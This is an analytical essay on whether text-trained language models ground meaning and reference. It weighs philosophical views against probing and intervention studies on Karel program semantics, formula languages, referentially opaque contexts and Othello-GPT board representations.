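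Putnam's speaker has some inferential competence with "beech" but hardly any referential competence. The word still refers to beeches when that speaker uses it, so a test of either competence is not necessarily a test of reference. Harnad disagrees, because he requires referential competence for at least a core set of words.

Text-only models are plainly suited to inferential competence. It is less clear what would count as applying a word when all input is text. If a note gives a blood sugar reading and the model answers "diabetes", one could call this another relation between tokens, though doctors also diagnose diabetes from a number on a report. Unlike the model, doctors can examine the patient, repeat the test and find out that the report was wrong.

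### Which results would matter

Suppose researchers train a model on clinical notes and find that they can predict each patient's blood sugar from the model's hidden states much more accurately than from simple features of the notes. When they change the direction in those states that represents blood sugar, the model's treatment advice changes as it should. Would this show that the word "diabetes", as the model uses it, refers to the disease?

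On a purely historical view, a probe's success or failure tells us almost nothing about whether a model's words refer. Luke has no inner model of Peano, but his word still refers. The relevant evidence is where the text came from and whether training preserves the link between a word and its earlier uses. A model trained on random strings that happened to match the notes would give the same results in every test as one trained on the notes, but its words would not refer. If speakers must also intend to follow the community's usage, as Kripke thought, researchers would have to test for that intention, which a probe for blood sugar does not do.

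The experiment matters much more on the function-based view. The probe provides evidence about whether a state carries information about the patient, and the intervention about whether the model uses it. A property that a probe can read but the model does not use, like tense in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, would not qualify. Researchers would also need the training history, because the two networks with identical parameters would get the same results on these tests. They could check whether the state grew stronger during training as it helped the model predict notes about patients, or as raters rewarded accurate answers. Mistakes would also provide evidence. If a misleading note about a healthy patient pushes the state towards "diabetic" and the model then recommends metformin, the state has apparently misrepresented the patient, as a state with that function could.

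Rhee would count one direction for blood sugar as only a small part of the evidence. A model with a profile for diabetes should also distinguish type 1 from type 2, recognise the same illness under another name, and revise its answer when someone corrects the diagnosis. Interventions could then show whether the same internal structure supports these uses. Marconi's distinction is another reason to vary the tests, since a model could draw every correct inference from "this patient has diabetes" and still be poor at identifying which patients have it.

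Baggio and Murphy would not accept any of these results as evidence of reference, because the model would still lack communicative intentions and a place in the world from which to speak. The results might support their weaker claim that the model's output is about diabetes. Harnad would not accept them either, however well the model did, because he would want a robot that can learn to recognise and handle the things its basic words stand for, and whose abilities are indistinguishable from a person's over a lifetime.

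## Programs and formal languages whose meanings are known exactly

The definition of a programming language fixes what each instruction does. Researchers can therefore run a program, record its exact state after every step, and compare that state with what a probe reads from a model. A probe for whether a patient has diabetes is harder to check, because researchers have to decide who counts as having it, and the records they check against may be wrong.

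Bender and Koller also argued that a learner given all the Java code on GitHub would never learn what the code does when it runs, since code is only form. They made an exception for unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should produce for a certain input and so put a little of its meaning into the text. But they thought the learner's developers would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret such tests.

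### A robot in a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model that had no such built-in ability. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version has five instructions. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. There are no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

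They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions. For each program they drew five random 8 × 8 grids, ran the program on each and recorded the final grid. Each training example consists of the five pairs of starting and final grids, written out with one token per square, followed by the program. The examples don't include the intermediate states. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on these examples using only next-token prediction.

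To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it the grids from 10,000 new examples and had it write the programs. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into their final grids. By the end of training, 92.4 percent were correct.

The model learned in three phases. For the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and about 10 percent were correct. Over the next quarter, the programs became much more varied, but the share of correct ones reached only 25 percent. In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed, while the share of correct programs rose above 90 percent. The model apparently learned what programs look like well before it learned what each one does.

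As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden state, averaged over the layers. They also ran the unfinished program to find the direction the robot faced, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The probes had to predict these three things from the saved states. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2 percent for a linear probe and 82.3 percent for a probe with two hidden layers.

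The scores were lowest in the middle phase and rose through the last one. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the share of correct programs (*R*² = 0.904). That figure comes from about ten snapshots of one training run, and any two quantities that improve late in training will correlate, whether or not one depends on the other. Early scores were also misleading, because a fifth of the way through training the model answered every task with nine `pickMarker` instructions. The robot never moved, so the probe's task was almost trivial.

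The first five steps of a program help test whether the model simply remembered the states. Every training program has at least six instructions, so the training text never shows the grid after a program of one to five. The probe with two hidden layers still read the robot's direction at these steps with 87 to 89 percent accuracy. Its accuracy for position fell from 93 percent after one instruction to 75 percent after five, as expected if small errors build up from step to step. The linear probe's results also showed signs of memory, because its accuracy for direction jumped from 51.5 to 59.9 percent at the sixth instruction, the first point at which the training text included final grids.

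Jin and Rinard also report that probes could predict states that would result from instructions the model had not written yet, which they take as a sign that the model encodes what it is about to write. The evidence for this is thin. Two steps ahead, their best probe scored 77.3 percent, but assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6 percent. One step ahead, the probe scored 79.2 percent, lower than the 83.9 percent from assuming no change.

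### Changing what the instructions mean

These probes have a problem that the usual control task cannot solve. The hidden state might contain only the starting grid and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might learn to execute them. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels would not test it, because no procedure for executing instructions produces random labels, so a probe that had learned to execute programs would fail on them too. They therefore needed wrong labels that were just as systematic as the right ones, which they obtained as follows:

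1. Keep the trained model, the programs it wrote and the hidden states saved along the way.
2. Give the instructions new meanings, for example by exchanging `turnLeft` and `turnRight`.
3. Run the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the robot's state after each instruction.
4. Train a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

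Suppose the robot faces north and the program is `turnRight`, `move`. Normally the robot ends up one square to the east, facing east. In one altered language, `turnRight` means "go forward" and `move` means "turn left", so the robot ends up one square to the north, facing west. If the hidden state only lists the instructions, a probe should learn either set of rules equally well. But if the hidden state already contains "one square east, facing east", a probe for the original language only has to extract that, while a probe for the altered language has to convert it to "one square north, facing west".

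Jin and Rinard tried two altered languages, one that swapped left and right and another that changed all five instructions. The scores below, in percent, are for the current state at the end of training.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right exchanged | All five changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

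Every score on an altered language is lower than the matching score on the real one, which counts against the idea that the probe alone accounts for the results. But the drops are much smaller than the scores. The strongest probe still reached 76.1 percent on a language the model had never encountered, so only the 6.2-point drop from its 82.3 percent on the real language might be evidence about the model.

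The procedure intervenes on the probe's labels without changing the model's hidden state, so it cannot show whether the model uses the robot's position to choose the next instruction. In Li and colleagues' terms, it bears on whether the world model is learned, not on whether it is causal.

### Latent causal probing

In a follow-up, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found two faults in their own comparison. First, the hidden states came from programs that the model had written when given the final grids. Those grids depend on the instructions' original meanings, so they favoured the original labels. Second, in the language with all five instructions changed, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` turn the robot, whereas normally they affect neither its position nor its direction. The new probe therefore had to track more changes, and might have scored lower for that reason alone.

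Their new method starts from a question about the model's training: how much worse would the probe do if the model had learned from a world with different rules? Let *A*(*X*, *Y*) be the accuracy of a probe for the states of world *Y* on a model trained on text from world *X*. If *M* is the real world and *M*′ the altered one, the quantity of interest is

*A*(*M*, *M*) − *A*(*M*′, *M*)

Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model on text from *M*′. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing *M*′ to meet two conditions:

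*A*(*M*′, *M*′) ≥ *A*(*M*, *M*) and *A*(*M*, *M*′) ≥ *A*(*M*′, *M*)

The first condition ensures that the altered world is not simply harder. The second ensures that *A*(*M*, *M*) − *A*(*M*, *M*′) is at most the quantity of interest. Measuring this difference requires only a second probe on the same model. If the difference is positive, the model's training must have contributed to the probe's score.

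To meet the conditions, they kept the marker instructions unchanged and permuted the other three, so the altered language had the same operations under different names. They also replaced the model's own programs with random ones and put a copy of the starting grid where the final grid should be, so nothing in the text revealed the outcome.

The follow-up also distinguishes states that training had fixed from those it had left open. The same text can fit more than one account of what happens between a program's start and end. If the only example were a program that puts down a marker and then turns right, `putMarker` might send the robot to a random square and `turnRight` might bring it back, put down the marker and turn it. The final grid would be the same. With a large corpus, Jin and Rinard treat the states after 6 to 10 instructions as fixed, because training had shown such states as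 final grids. They treat the states after 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 instructions as open.

The probe with two hidden layers scored about 51 percent on the fixed states, and about 15 points remained after subtracting its score on the altered language. It scored higher on the open states, about 58 percent, but only about 7 points remained. Someone comparing only the raw scores would have concluded that the model encoded more about the states missing from its training data. The score left after subtraction was also positive for a probe trained on fixed states and tested on open ones, and for the reverse.

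One result weakens the earlier study. When Jin and Rinard again exchanged only left and right, the difference was just noise around zero. There were signs of this in the first study, where blanking out the final grids shrank the gap for exchanged turns to 0.7 points or less, while the gap for the other altered language stayed between 4 and 15. Jin and Rinard explain that exchanging left and right usually just mirrors the robot's path, so the two sets of labels are easy to convert into each other. That is plausible, and a second altered language, with `move` and `turnLeft` exchanged, gave nearly the same results as their main one. They also point out that the difference is only a lower bound, so a zero doesn't count against the model. But then a researcher could try several altered languages and report the one that worked, so it would be better to choose the language in advance.

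Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to ordinary language, because it requires knowing what the text would have been if the rules had been different. For example, they ask what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

### Models that write ordinary code

Researchers now use similar probes on models trained on real code. *CodeRL+* (2025) describes one for a seven-billion-parameter model. The experimenters run the code the model wrote, record the final value of each numerical variable, and train a probe to predict that value from the hidden state where the variable last appears. The paper treats a lower error as better alignment with what the code does. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) adds a control that trains the probes on shuffled labels. This control does not rule out that the probes are reading a record of the code's syntax, and *From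 Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a model may be unable to use a value that a probe can read.

Researchers can also change the meaning of a symbol in the prompt and check the model's answer. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models small programs and formal rules for executing them. In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` meant subtraction. In another, the operators were replaced with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that models will rarely have seen.

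On short programs written by people, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters predicted the final result correctly 95 percent of the time under the normal rules, 77 percent with the unfamiliar letters and 3 percent with the exchanged operators. GPT-5-mini scored 100, 99 and 79 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99, 100 and 98 percent, but on long machine-generated programs it fell from 69 percent to 39 when the operators were exchanged. All of these models are more than a year old. The differences between them suggest that the problem is not inherent in language models.

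Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most of the models relied on associations from training instead of the rules they were given. The scores support this, but they don't show that the associations were shallow, because a model that had thoroughly learned that `+` means addition would also have trouble treating it as subtraction. The better scores with unfamiliar letters show that several of the models could follow the rules when the symbols had no conflicting meaning from training.

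### When meaning depends on context

Natural language is less regular than Karel, in which an instruction always follows the same rule. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this irregularity makes meaning harder to learn. The paper calls a language strongly transparent if every expression denotes the same thing in every context. Merrill and others had proved in 2021 that for any such language, a learner can work out which expressions are equivalent if it can query whether two expressions denote the same thing. The proof allows unlimited queries, so it doesn't show what a network would learn from a fixed body of text.

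Wu and colleagues used a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The training text consisted of equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F). No equation had T or F alone on one side, so the text never gave a formula's value directly. They trained two models from scratch, one that predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and one that filled in blanks, like RoBERTa. They then used a probe to predict from the hidden states of two new formulas whether their values were equal.

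The probe was right 98.8 percent of the time on the next-token model, compared with 49.9 percent on an untrained network. On the fill-in model it was right only 50.1 percent of the time, and a more flexible probe reached 63.8 percent. The fill-in model could still evaluate formulas, though the probe didn't detect this. When Wu and colleagues instead checked whether the model gave T or F the higher probability in a suitable blank, it was right 95.4 percent of the time.

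They then made meaning depend on context but kept the grammar the same. In the new language, (¬T) also turns every T in the formula next to it into F, and (¬F) does the reverse. For example, ((¬T)∨(T∨F)) is normally true because its second half is true. Under the new rule, the T in the second half counts as F, so the whole formula is false.

For the next-token model, the probe's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 79.9 percent. Accuracy without a probe fell from 97.0 to 91.1 percent and varied much more with the wording of the test. The fill-in model dropped to chance. Meaning was therefore harder to learn in the context-dependent language, but not impossible. Context-dependence itself may not be the cause, since evaluating a formula also takes more steps in that language. Wu and colleagues suggest that some other property of a language may better predict whether models can learn its meaning.

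Success also depended on the training text. Whenever *a*=*b* was in the text, Wu and colleagues made sure that *b*=*a*, *a*=*a* and *b*=*b* were too. Without the *a*=*a* equations, the probe did no better than chance, even for the transparent language. English has sentences that work like equations, such as "Yuri Gagarin was the first person in space", but people rarely write ones of the form *a*=*a*, such as "Yuri Gagarin was Yuri Gagarin".

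### Superman and Clark Kent

"Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, because Lois may not know that Superman is Clark Kent. Philosophers call contexts like "Lois Lane believes..." referentially opaque. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* traces the puzzle to Gottlob Frege in 1892 and its modern form to W. V. Quine in the 1950s.

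Wu and colleagues prove that a language with opaque contexts cannot be strongly transparent if the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. If both names denoted the same thing in every context, replacing one with the other in the sentence about Lois would not change the meaning of any part, so it would not change the meaning of the sentence. But the replacement does change the sentence's meaning.

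Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, both released by 2019, reflected when two expressions for the same thing are interchangeable. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, since she may not know that he went to space. A probe scored 100 percent on such simple pairs, but it could succeed by spotting verbs like "wants". The researchers therefore joined a clause of each type into one sentence, so that every pair contained both kinds of verb. The probe's accuracy fell to 50.4 percent for GPT-2 and 51.0 percent for BERT, where guessing gives about 50 percent.

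The labels in this experiment are open to dispute. "She wants to meet the first person in space" can also mean that she wants to meet a certain man, whether or not she thinks of him as the first person in space. On that reading, the sentences about Gagarin are equivalent, and Wu and colleagues concede that people without training would probably call them equivalent. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) tested whether language models could tell which of the two readings was intended, and found the models of the time unreliable, especially when the description picked out a particular individual.

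Researchers have tested later models by their answers. In *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 accepted "Madrid" in place of "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about what Maria thinks, even though the new sentence said she thought Madrid was not always Madrid. This was one of a few handmade examples. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) draws the much stronger conclusion that neural networks cannot handle such contexts because they are "purely extensional", registering only what an expression refers to. But a text-trained network begins with different vectors for "Superman" and "Clark Kent", so one would expect it to have more trouble learning that they are the same person than telling the names apart.

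Newer models are better at distinguishing beliefs from facts. Nature Asia (2025) summarises a study by Suzgun and colleagues in which models had to acknowledge beliefs attributed to another person ("Mary believes that…"). When the belief was false, accuracy dropped by 15.5 percent in models released before May 2024 and by 1.6 percent in newer ones. A model needs this ability to handle the sentence about Lois, but the study did not test replacing one name with another for the same thing.

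*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tested separately what a phrase refers to and how it does so. The prompts listed who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child among six people. One task was to name the person that a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" refers to, and the other was to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Five models averaged 79.8 percent on naming the person and 95.0 percent on writing the formula, while people scored 82.8 and 71.1 percent. The models were given longer phrases than the people were, but the contrast held on phrases of equal length.

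Evelo and colleagues take this as evidence that language models lack referential grounding. A simpler explanation is that finding the person takes several lookups in a list, whereas writing the English formula only requires rearranging the words of the question. When arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations, the formula task required lookups too, and the models still did better on it than on finding the person, although the "person" was even then another symbol in the prompt.

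### From programs to words for things

The same objection applies to Karel, since the grids that `turnRight` acts on are strings of tokens in the training text. A sceptic can accept that the model learned how programs transform grids and still deny that it could learn from text what "diabetes" refers to.

Jin and Rinard reply to Bender and Koller on the narrower point of whether developers would have to supply a model with the ability to interpret unit tests. The pairs of starting and final grids work as unit tests, and their model learned part of the language's semantics from them without that ability built in. This is a good answer on that point, but it doesn't extend to words for things, and they do not say that it does. They set out to reject the hypothesis that code models trained only to predict the next token do not model the formal semantics of the programming language.

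Wu and colleagues study something even further from reference, because they define understanding a language as being able to tell how its expressions relate, such as whether two are equivalent. Their equations don't determine which symbol stands for truth. If T meant false, F meant true, and the symbols for "and" and "or" swapped meanings, every equation in the training text would still hold. This is a small, exact version of Twin Earth, since the same text fits two assignments of meaning and a model could score perfectly on equivalence under either.

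On Coelho Mollo and Millière's function-based view, the robot experiments come closer to the right kind of evidence. The text doesn't give the robot's position halfway through a program, but a model that tracked it could write better programs, so training might favour an internal state because it tracks that position. Supporting that claim would require changing the state and checking whether the model writes a different program.

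Jin and Rinard assume that the text and the rules together determine every hidden value. This holds in Karel, where anyone with the starting grid and the program can calculate exactly where the robot is. But a clinical note doesn't determine a patient's blood sugar, since two patients with identical notes can have different readings. This is another difference between robots and patients that no probe can remove.

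## Othello: reading and editing a board the model never saw

In the board game Othello, as in Karel, the starting position and the moves determine everything a probe might look for. Unlike Jin and Rinard in their robot experiments, Othello researchers have also changed the position encoded inside a model and checked whether its predictions changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière use this work as their main evidence that next-token training can give an internal state the function of tracking something outside the text.

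### The game and the model

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Two discs of each colour fill the four centre squares at the start, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in an unbroken row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn.

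A record of the game lists only the squares where the players put their discs, not which discs they turned over, and a disc can change colour several times. Yet whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, sometimes including discs at the far end of the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc had its own token. These tokens started as random vectors, so the model began with no information that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. A version trained on a much smaller set of championship games predicted an illegal move 5.17 percent of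 the time.

To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

### Reading the board and changing it

For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether the square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes got 20.4 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 percent they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with at least 25 percent on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

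The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board from the moves instead of reading it from the network. Jin and Rinard faced the same problem with Karel. Comparing against an untrained network only partly addresses it, because training might encode the list of moves in a form that makes the board easier for the probe to compute.

The edits are better evidence. Li and colleagues chose a disc and adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because the later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then counted the model's errors on the altered board, including both the illegal squares it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without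 the edit. On 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The model can't have memorised the legal moves for those boards from its training games.

Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to a crow that hears a game of Othello through the window, starts calling out legal moves, and turns out to have laid out the board position in two kinds of seeds. Probing the model is like finding the seeds, and editing it is like swapping one seed for the other kind and checking whether the crow's next call fits the new layout.

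### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the nonlinearity came from how the discs were labelled. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent.

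A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *o* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is

*c* = *o* × *t*

Suppose the hidden state has one direction for *o* and another for *t*. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, *ao* + *bt* + *k*, and classify the disc as black when the sum is positive. Black discs have either *o* = *t* = 1 or *o* = *t* = −1, so *a* + *b* + *k* and −*a* − *b* + *k* must both be positive. Adding them shows that *k* must be positive. White discs have *o* and *t* of opposite signs, and the same steps show that *k* must be negative, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute the product of *o* and *t*.

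So the nonlinear probe was doing part of the work after all, but only the easy part of converting "mine" into "black" or "white".

Because the mine/yours code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding one vector to the hidden state at each layer. A 4 × 4 board is enough to show how an edit works. Black (B) has opened at a2 and flipped the disc on b2, and white (W) moves next. Asterisks mark white's legal moves.

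```
   Before the edit        After the edit

     a  b  c  d             a  b  c  d
  1  *  .  *  .          1  *  *  *  *
  2  B  B  B  .          2  B  B  B  .
  3  *  B  W  .          3  .  W  W  .
  4  .  .  .  .          4  .  .  .  .
```

White's only disc is on c3. White can trap b2 by playing a1, b3 by playing a3, or c2 by playing c1. Now we add the direction for "b3 is mine":

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*(b3, mine)

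Since white is about to move, this makes b3 white. If black had been about to move, the same vector would have made it black. With b3 white, playing a3 no longer traps anything, so it should disappear from the model's predictions. But b1 now traps b2, and d1 traps c2, so both should appear. If the edit had no effect, the model would make three errors: still predicting a3, and missing b1 and d1. No game can reach the altered board, because black's opening move always leaves four black discs and one white.

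On the full board, this method left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for whether a disc had just changed colour. Subtracting this direction, to simulate the disc not having turned over, reduced the average from 1.69 errors to 0.49. The effect is weaker, but it suggests that the model uses information about captures as well as about the resulting position.

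From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this becomes more common towards the end. The model may have a shortcut for crowded boards, where an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. But the edits still worked well late in the game, so the model seems to keep using the board.

### Does the choice of labels decide the answer?

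The labels "mine" and "yours" have a good justification beyond the probe's success with them. That success alone could seem suspicious, since the probe failed with a different set of labels, and a tester who tries enough labels will eventually find some that work. But the rule for legal moves is the same for both players in these terms, so a model that uses them needs only one version of the rule. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention mechanism that attended only to the current player's moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's. Most importantly, the edits changed the predictions as the labels implied.

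Garg then checked how much better the probes predict the board than simple facts about the moves do. The weakest of three floors used only the square's position and the move number, and predicted the square's state with 0.62 accuracy. The second also used whether a player had placed a disc there in the last four moves and how far the square was from the latest move, and reached 0.66. The strongest also used which player had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which in effect describes the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. The table compares the probes with this strongest floor. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board.

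| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a program that ignores captures, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks them. A linear probe that uses "mine" and "yours" instead closes 92 percent of the gap between that program and perfect knowledge of the board. Garg trained these probes on fewer positions than the original researchers did, which helps explain why the nonlinear probe scored only 0.89. The 45 percent of the gap that it closes is therefore probably an underestimate.

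Someone who had tried only a linear probe with black/white labels would have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent the board. Similarly, a linear probe for "high blood sugar" might fail on a medical model that represents whether each patient's blood sugar is above or below their own usual level.

### A bag of heuristics

A person could track the board by turning over discs after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need a layer for each move to do this. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the model must work out the discs' colours in some other way.

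In 2024, a group of researchers proposed that OthelloGPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each concern a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it can be wrong, and other parts of the model have to correct it. It also applies only to those squares, so the model would need another rule for the same pattern one row down.

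Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active the neuron will be from a short series of yes/no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a diagonal line of the opponent's discs.

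They then switched off the neurons for one pattern. The probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 when a different pattern made the same move legal. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move lost more than 99 percent of its probability in 7.7 percent of positions with the targeted pattern, and in 0.76 percent of the others. The neurons have the effect that their descriptions predict, but the model usually kept predicting the move, so the trees cannot have captured everything that supports that prediction.

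This supports part of the bag-of-heuristics proposal. A full explanation has to cover two steps, how the model gets from the moves to the board and how it gets from the board to the legal moves. The clearest rules that Singh and colleagues found belong to the second step. Those rules are stated in terms of mine, yours and empty squares, so they are evidence that the model uses a representation of the board.

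The evidence on the first step is more mixed. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that the attention layers roughly copy each disc's colour forward from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that turned the disc over. The model then has to update the colours for the latest capture. Maar expected single neurons to each handle one kind of capture, such as one disc trapped in a certain direction. But when he kept only the neurons that seemed relevant to the current captures, the model mostly updated the colours no better than with all the neurons switched off. He calls this "mild evidence" against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and warns that he tested only a narrow set of rules and may have had a bug in his code. Several neurons could also share a rule, which this test would miss.

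The model's mistakes are consistent with imperfect rules. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top prediction is legal. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1 percent at move 58. A program that applied the rules exactly would give illegal moves no probability. However, missed turns may explain some of these errors, because the move list doesn't show when a player misses a turn. Garg found that the top prediction was legal 99.94 percent of the time overall but 98.67 percent after a missed turn.

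### Other models and other rules

Most of these results come from one trained model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other models on the same data, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. This is good evidence that other models can also learn to predict legal moves.

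Their evidence about the board is weaker. They looked for a linear map that would align one model's hidden states with another's, rather than probing individual squares. They report similarities of 69 to 97 percent across pairs of models. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they predicted illegal moves 24 to 38 percent of the time. Such models could resemble each other because they all track the move number and which squares are occupied, even if they get the colours of many discs wrong.

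Yuan and Søgaard also present the result as a counterexample to Harnad's claim that symbols need a connection to the world. But they connected the hidden states of one model trained on move lists to those of another. Harnad could reply that this is like translating between two dictionaries without understanding either.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) asked what happens when one model has to learn two sets of rules. They trained models the size of Othello-GPT on equal mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps. In another, players can move next to any of their own discs, and trapped discs disappear from the board.

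The model largely used the same board for standard Othello and a variant, rather than keeping a separate one for each. Chawla and colleagues edited the board in the variant using the directions that a probe had found for standard Othello, and the edits worked nearly as well as with the variant's own directions. This is hard to explain if the probe had only picked up habits of play in one game. The model seems to have represented the squares and their owners, which the two games share.

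Many sequences of moves are legal in both standard Othello and the variant with fewer captures but lead to different boards. A few components in the model's fourth and fifth layers help determine which game's rules it follows. Chawla and colleagues examined positions where the moves so far fit both games, and measured the probability the model gave to next moves that were legal in only one. Standard Othello's share of that probability was 0.48. By adjusting the components in one direction or the other, they could raise the share to 0.68 or cut it to 0.01.

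Long sequences that fit both standard Othello and the variant in which discs disappear almost never occur in training. On such sequences, a probe could read the standard board with about 99 percent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 percent. The model apparently maintains a second board only where that helps it predict the next move, as one would expect from Coelho Mollo and Millière's account.

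The experiment most relevant to words used the standard rules with two vocabularies. Chawla and colleagues created the second by shuffling the tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. The directions that represented the board in the two vocabularies looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the best possible rotation. They also found one rotation that worked for hidden states at every layer but the last. When they applied it partway through a game in the first vocabulary, the model predicted the correct moves in the second. The model had learned the same relations between squares under both sets of names. The 0.68 baseline also shows how similar unrelated vectors can become after alignment, but it doesn't apply directly to Yuan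 and Søgaard's scores because they used a different method.

### Can many local rules add up to a board?

The mine/yours board meets the definition of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, because the definition does not specify how the earlier layers should compute what the probe reads. It also meets their further conditions reasonably well. Simple facts about the moves are not enough to work out the board, the list of legal next moves does not determine many of the colours, and editing the board changes the model's predictions.

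Singh and colleagues add that the model seems to have only one such board. When they removed the original probe's directions at the end of layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained, the new probe did no better than chance. This test could miss a second copy stored in a nonlinear form.

Reading each of the 64 squares separately does not show that the model represents them as a connected board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for structure that these readouts share. The readouts use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each square. They could rebuild these directions from one vector per square, one vector per state, and a shared rule for combining them. About 60 percent of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the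 board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24 percent for artificial hidden states that encoded the same boards with random vectors. The square vectors therefore form something like a grid, though Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself uses this structure.

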